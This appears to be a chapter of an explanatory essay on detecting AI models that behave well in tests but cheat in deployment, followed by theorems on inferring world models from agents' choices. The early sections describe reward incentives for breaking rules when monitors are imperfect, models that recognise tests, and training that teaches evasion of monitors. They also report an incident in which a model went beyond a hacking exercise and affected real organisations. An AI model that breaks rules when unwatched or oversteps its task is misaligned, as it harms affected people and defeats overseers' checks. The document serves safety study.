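*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a reason why ordinary training might teach an AI assistant to keep safety rules in some settings and break them in others. Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for finishing a task, and finishes 50% of tasks if it keeps the rules and 90% if it breaks them. A monitor catches 20% of violations, and the assistant loses 1 point for each one caught. Breaking the rules then earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, and keeping them earns 0.5. In separate safety training, where the monitor catches every violation, breaking them would earn −0.1. An assistant that can tell the two settings apart therefore earns most by keeping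 the rules in safety training and breaking them in ordinary training.

This makes the conditional rule much less far-fetched than a rule of cheating on Tuesdays. But this is an argument about incentives, and how often training produces such a rule depends on how good the monitor is and whether the model ever happens to try the violations that get rewarded.

The starting odds are therefore partly an empirical matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models. Measurements like these could replace some of the guesswork. They would be harder to make for a trait that appears only outside tests, because researchers have to detect a trait before they can measure how common it is.

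### Making tests look like real use

If a model saw nothing in tests that distinguished them from real use, it couldn't behave differently in them. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound for the cases in between. Let V be the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in tests and in use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model sees and which of the two settings it is in, when both are equally likely. This measures how much its input reveals about the setting, and is 0 if it reveals nothing. Then

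V ≤ √(2I).

Suppose tests and real tasks differ only in a phrase that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real tasks. Then I is about 0.005, so V is at most 0.10. If the assistant never cheats in tests, it cheats on at most 10% of real tasks. To lower this limit to one task in a thousand, the evaluator would have to reduce I to 0.0000005.

He also has to know the value of I. He could train a program to guess whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. If it guesses right 55% of the time, the two kinds of transcript are at least 0.10 apart. If it does no better than chance, a more capable program might still find a difference.

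Replaying real users' questions avoids much of this problem when the model only has to answer them. The problem is harder to avoid when the model takes actions, because someone has to simulate whatever it acts on, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas.

Testing in the real world instead can affect people outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off and access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

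Those runs did provide evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published a month after the institute's report, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A failed test can show that a model doesn't always behave well, even though no number of passes can prove that it does.

### Watching the model after release

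Real use includes the situations that evaluators didn't think of or couldn't imitate. If the assistant completes a million real tasks without cheating, the company can be 95% confident that it cheats on fewer than about 3 in a million tasks of that kind. This bound holds whether or not the model can recognise a test.

It does assume that the company would notice the cheating. A user whose program seems to work may never look further. What users fail to see would then distort the company's statistics, just as what raters fail to see distorts ratings during training. Baum adds that training against an imperfect monitor can make a model better at evading it.

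Past use may also contain no example of the situation that matters most, such as the first time someone gives the assistant control of a bank's payments. Waiting for the evidence may be acceptable for mistakes that the company can reverse, but it would learn about the others only when the harm occurs.

### Looking inside

The theorem concerns an evaluator who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Two rules that produce the same behaviour in every test may still involve different internal activity. If they do, they are not observationally equivalent for an evaluator who also records that activity.

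The evaluator still has to know what the activity means. Santos-Grueiro doesn't think current tools can provide robust guarantees, and notes that nobody has established which internal features correspond to reliably good behaviour. An audit like the one for Mythos 5.2 can show that a model recognises when it is being tested, but a model that never cheats might recognise tests just as often.

In another example from the Mythos Preview system card, a user pressed the model for help with an illegal online marketplace. The readout described an adversarial safety evaluation, and the model refused, apparently for ethical reasons. We can't tell from the readout alone whether the model would have refused a real criminal.

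The evaluator could come closer to settling this by suppressing the internal activity that represents a test and seeing whether the model still refuses. The freight planner could intervene in a similar way by sending a shipment just after a late one. If the model then helped the user, that would be strong evidence that the refusal depended on recognising the test, as long as the change hadn't otherwise damaged the model. If it still refused, the evaluator would have some evidence against a conditional rule, but only for this request, and only if he had found all the activity that represents a test.

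What happened to Google's written reasoning could also happen to internal readouts. If a developer penalised a model for suspicious-looking readouts, training could make them rarer without changing the behaviour they were supposed to reveal.

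## Agents whose behaviour does reveal their environment

The engineer with the camera couldn't tell whether the tunnel took 20 minutes or 40, because the courier took the bridge in both towns. If he could hold up traffic at the bridge for k minutes each morning, and told her k before she set out, the bridge would take 15 + k minutes. She would switch to the tunnel once k passed 5 in the town with the 20-minute tunnel, and 25 in the other. He could then work out how long the tunnel takes by adding 15 minutes to the delay at which she switched.

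Researchers at Google DeepMind have turned this idea into two theorems. An agent that chooses well in enough different situations must know a good deal about its environment, and a learner can recover that knowledge from the agent's choices.

### An agent that copes with changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment that somebody may have altered. The agent hears what has changed and must choose well without practice under the new conditions. The learner knows the agent's payoffs and sees what it chooses after each change, but doesn't know how the parts of the environment affect one another.

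For example, an ice-cream seller decides each morning whether to open her stall on the beach. She earns 60 coins on a busy day and loses 40 on a quiet one. The beach is busier on days with a fair, but the learner doesn't know why. The fair may draw the crowds, or the organisers may hold it on days when they expect crowds anyway. Records of fairs and crowds can look the same in both cases.

Now suppose that the town council draws lots. With probability q it orders a fair, and otherwise it closes the beach, which guarantees a quiet day. The seller knows q but not the result of the draw. If r is the chance of a busy day when the council orders a fair, opening the stall earns her on average

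q × [60r − 40(1 − r)] − 40(1 − q) = 100qr − 40.

She should therefore open when qr is above 0.4. If the learner sees her start to open at q = 0.5, he can conclude that r is 0.8. The council then runs a second series of draws in which it cancels the fair instead of ordering one. If she now starts to open only at q = 0.8, a day without a fair has a 50% chance of being busy. The fair must draw people to the beach, because otherwise the council's orders wouldn't affect the crowd and she would start to open at the same q in both series.

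Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. If an agent chooses optimally after every such change and every random mixture of changes, its choices determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its payoff. The rare exceptions include cases where a variable affects how widely the payoff varies but not its average.

An imperfect agent's behaviour can still reveal its environment approximately. Suppose the seller's choices may cost her up to 5 coins a day on average. With r = 0.8, she could switch anywhere between q = 0.44 and q = 0.56, so the learner's estimate of r could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.91. For small losses, the error in the estimate grows in proportion to the loss. The learner may also miss weak causal links.

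The theorem applies only if the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable, which is a lot to ask of a real agent. It also covers only decisions that don't change the environment, so it wouldn't apply if opening the stall attracted a crowd.

### Reading a probability from a change of choice

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment is a Markov decision process like the cat's, but without rewards. Instead, the agent gets a goal, which may have many steps, and tries to make success as likely as possible.

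Imagine a robot in a building with a sticky door. Each push opens the door with probability p, which the learner wants to find. He gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- wave its left arm, then push the door 100 times and open it at most k times
- wave its right arm, then push the door 100 times and open it more than k times.

Waving doesn't affect the door, so the robot's first move only shows which result it is aiming for. The robot can take as long as it likes to return to the door between pushes, and we assume it can always get back eventually. Therefore, p is the only feature of the building that affects its chance of success.

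Suppose p is 35%. If k is 34, the robot has a 46% chance of opening the door at most k times and a 54% chance of opening it more often, so it should wave its right arm. If k is 35, those chances are 55% and 45%, so it should wave its left arm. The learner raises k from 0, sees the robot switch arms at 35, and estimates p as 35/100.

An optimal robot would switch at 35 for any p between about 34.6% and 35.5%, so the estimate is accurate to about half a percentage point. Counting the openings in 100 real pushes would give a standard error of almost 5 points. The learner can do better because the robot's policy already reflects p, and he needs to see only its first move. He can find the switching point in at most seven questions by halving the range of k each time. He can fill in the whole table of transition probabilities by repeating this for every state, action and result.

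### Less competent robots and longer goals

Richens and colleagues measure an agent's competence by its failure rate δ. Its chance of achieving any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A robot with a failure rate of 20% can therefore aim for the less likely result only if that result is at least 80% as likely as the other. The table shows where robots of different competence could switch if p is 35% and they make 100 pushes.

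| Failure rate | Possible switching points | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 4.8 points |
| 20% | 34 to 36 | 5.3 points |
| 50% | 33 to 37 | 6.7 points |
| 90% | 29 to 41 | 15.1 points |

The last column comes from their general guarantee. With n pushes,

error ≤ √(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))).

The guarantee is stated in terms of a goal's depth, which is the number of steps in the goal (2n + 1 for n pushes). It is loose in this example, but it holds for any number of pushes and any failure rate below 100%.

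Watching even a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate narrows p to a range of 12 percentage points. The odds change quickly as k moves away from 35, so a robot that switched much too early or too late would be aiming for something very unlikely. Longer goals narrow the range further. With 10,000 pushes, a robot with a failure rate of 50% would have to switch when k is between roughly 34.8% and 35.2% of the pushes, a range about a tenth as wide as with 100 pushes. For a nearly optimal robot, the error in the estimate of p is proportional to δ/√n, plus a term proportional to 1/n.

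Rare events are harder to detect. If the door opened on one push in a thousand, an optimal robot with 100 pushes would always bet on the door staying shut, as it would if the door were welded. The learner could tell the two doors apart only with goals of at least 693 pushes, the point at which the rarely opening door is more likely than not to open at least once. A robot that never has to plan that far ahead does not need to know about such events.

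Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each agent on a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps. With goals of depth 100, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.156 on average for the agents with the least training and 0.032 for those with the most. Raising the depth to 600 made almost no difference.

The remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times, so its estimates would typically be off by about 0.03. The learner seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned, including their mistakes. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average. The test was favourable, though, because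 the agents chose by comparing probabilities in an explicit model of the environment. The theorem assumes nothing about how an agent works, and Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that an agent uses such a model to plan.

### Why one step is not enough

Suppose the robot only receives goals that succeed or fail on its next move, such as being outside after one move. If it pushes the front door instead of the side door, the learner can conclude that the front door is at least as likely to open, but the probabilities could be 90% and 80%, or 9% and 8%.

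If both doors are equally likely to open, either choice is optimal, whatever that probability is. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that an agent's optimal choices for all one-step goals do not narrow the possible values of any single transition probability.

With the longer goals, the robot could announce its aim before pushing the door. With a one-step goal, the announcement and the attempt are the same move, so the learner can't ask the robot to choose between the door opening and staying shut. If the robot can first signal its aim with a wave, even one push is informative, because the aim it chooses shows whether p is above or below one half.

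A complete table of transition probabilities contains less information than a causal model. If the fair and the crowd can both change overnight, the table gives the probability of each combination tomorrow, but it doesn't show whether the fair draws the crowd. An agent can therefore be perfect at every goal in a fixed environment without the causal knowledge the ice-cream seller needs to cope with the council's orders.

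### Robots that toss coins or can't see where they are

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random and always sees what state it is in. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

A robot that tosses a fair coin to decide which arm to wave, and then does its best, succeeds half the time, whatever p and k are. This is always at least half the best possible chance, so its failure rate is never above 50%, yet its choices reveal nothing about p. Cifuentes proves that if the failure rate is below 50%, the learner can recover p, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. His method looks for the k at which the robot becomes more likely to wave its left arm than its right, so anyone using it in practice would have to ask the robot the same question many times.

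The robot's coin tosses also make the answer less precise. In Cifuentes's example, p is 35%, the robot makes 20 pushes and its failure rate is 20%. A robot that doesn't randomise would have to switch at exactly k = 7, but one that does could begin to favour its left arm at 6, 7 or 8.

Simpler goals can also work. Cifuentes has the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If p is 35%, an optimal robot would rather aim for one opening than for three failures in a row (27%), but would rather aim for two failures in a row (42%) than for one opening. These two choices place p between 31.8% and 38.2%, and comparisons between longer runs narrow the range further. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the length of the longest run.

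More surprisingly, the learner can recover p in the same way even when the agent can't see its state. Suppose every room in the building looks the same to the robot. If it wanders and acts at random, it will eventually have pushed the sticky door 100 times, perhaps without ever knowing that it was there. The only decision that matters is which arm to wave at the start, and the robot has to know p to make that decision well.

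This depends on goals that refer to the true state of the building and have no deadline. If the goals referred only to what the robot sees, and every room looked the same to it, the robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the doors. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities a learner could recover from such goals in general.

### How little one optimal policy reveals

The switching method requires a robot that will accept a great many goals, but a learner often sees an agent pursue only one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out exactly how much the learner can find out about the environment in that case. The learner knows the agent's reward function, starts with a uniform prior over all possible tables of transition probabilities, and then learns which policy is optimal.

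With n states and m actions, a policy that picks one action in each state can take mⁿ forms. Harwood and colleagues prove that each of these policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore provides

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits,

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The proof relabels actions. It starts with any environment in which policy A is optimal. In each state where policy B would choose a different action, it swaps the effects of the two actions. B then has the same effects in the new environment as A had in the old one, so B is optimal there. The swap pairs the environments that favour A with those that favour B, without changing how much of the space of environments they fill. Ties between policies are too rare to affect the calculation.

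With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, so learning which one is optimal provides 20 bits. The table of transition probabilities has 40 rows, one for each state and action. Each row contains 10 probabilities that add up to 1, so nine are free, and the whole table has 360 free numbers. Narrowing the possible tables to a region half as wide in every direction would take 360 bits, 18 times what the policy provides.

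The figure of 20 bits holds for every reward function that depends only on the state and isn't the same in all states. It also holds whether the agent discounts future rewards, adds them up over a fixed period or averages them over time, except that an agent that acts only once must be able to start in any state. The exact figure does depend on the prior, which must treat the actions alike. A learner who already knew, for example, that one action usually does nothing would need a different calculation. Harwood and colleagues also assume that the agent is optimal, never randomises and has no memory.

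Seeing the optimal policy for a second reward function would add at most another 20 bits. The learner can collect far more with the switching method because he keeps changing the goal. Asking seven questions about each of the 360 numbers would give him about 2,500 yes-or-no answers.

### What happens without the favourable conditions

These results are compatible with the earlier impossibility results because the learner has three advantages: he knows the goals, he chooses the questions, and the agent is competent in all the situations he asks about. If he could not choose the questions and the robot only worked on the goal with k = 10, an optimal robot would wave its right arm whether the door opened on 11% of pushes or on 90%, so the learner would be no better off than the engineer with his camera.

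Some uncertainty about the robot's goal affects the learner's inference surprisingly little. If the robot cared twice as much about success with "at most k" as with "more than k", it would switch at 33 instead of 35, and if it cared ten times as much, it would switch at 29. But a robot that ignored the goals and only wanted to wave its left arm would reveal nothing about its environment. A learner who had to infer both the goal and the beliefs from the same choices would face the same problem as in the example of the two commuters and their umbrellas.

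Richens and colleagues compare their method with inverse reinforcement learning, where the goal is unknown rather than the environment. Their method requires watching the agent pursue several goals, much as inverse reinforcement learning may require watching it in several environments.

Competence connects the agent's beliefs to the truth. If the robot wrongly believes that the door opens on 70% of pushes, it switches at 70. Richens and colleagues show that the same method then recovers the agent's own model of the environment, provided its choices fit that model well enough. The learner needs some other reason to think the robot is right before concluding anything about the real door.

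### Agents that are competent only in places

A single failure rate that covers every goal is a strong assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent that chooses using only the current state cannot satisfy this assumption, when there is no limit on goal length, unless it is optimal. For any failure rate below 100%, a non-optimal agent of this kind fails more often than that on some goal.

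Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes in n tries and exactly r + 1. With 100 pushes, an optimal robot prefers r + 1 openings when p is above (r + 1)/101, so the value of r at which its preference switches again locates p to within about half a percentage point.

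This gives a much tighter guarantee when the agent is close to optimal. For 100 pushes, a p of 35% and a failure rate of 1%, the largest possible error is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 4.8 under Richens and colleagues' bound. At a failure rate of 20%, though, the new bound is 8.4 points and the old one is 5.3. Exactly 35 openings and exactly 36 are almost equally likely, so a robot with that failure rate could switch anywhere from 30 to 40. More pushes don't remove this part of the error.

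The method also needs the true probability of a transition, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or past records, which the learner in the earlier examples didn't have. It checks the agent's choices against that probability before it certifies the transition. It can therefore be used to audit what an agent knows, but it can't by itself explore an environment that nobody has measured.

Lu and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't replace this check. The robot that wrongly believes the door opens 70% of the time answers all these questions exactly as a competent robot would if the door did open that often. More generally, they prove that whenever an agent falls short of the required competence on a set of goals, there is a different environment in which the same behaviour would meet the standard. That environment differs from the real one by more than a calculable amount in at least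 one transition probability.

In one experiment, an agent used an incomplete model of a 625-cell maze to plan its routes. When Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions they had certified, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The certificates correctly showed where the agent's plans could be trusted, but Lu and colleagues had used the maze's true probabilities to issue them.
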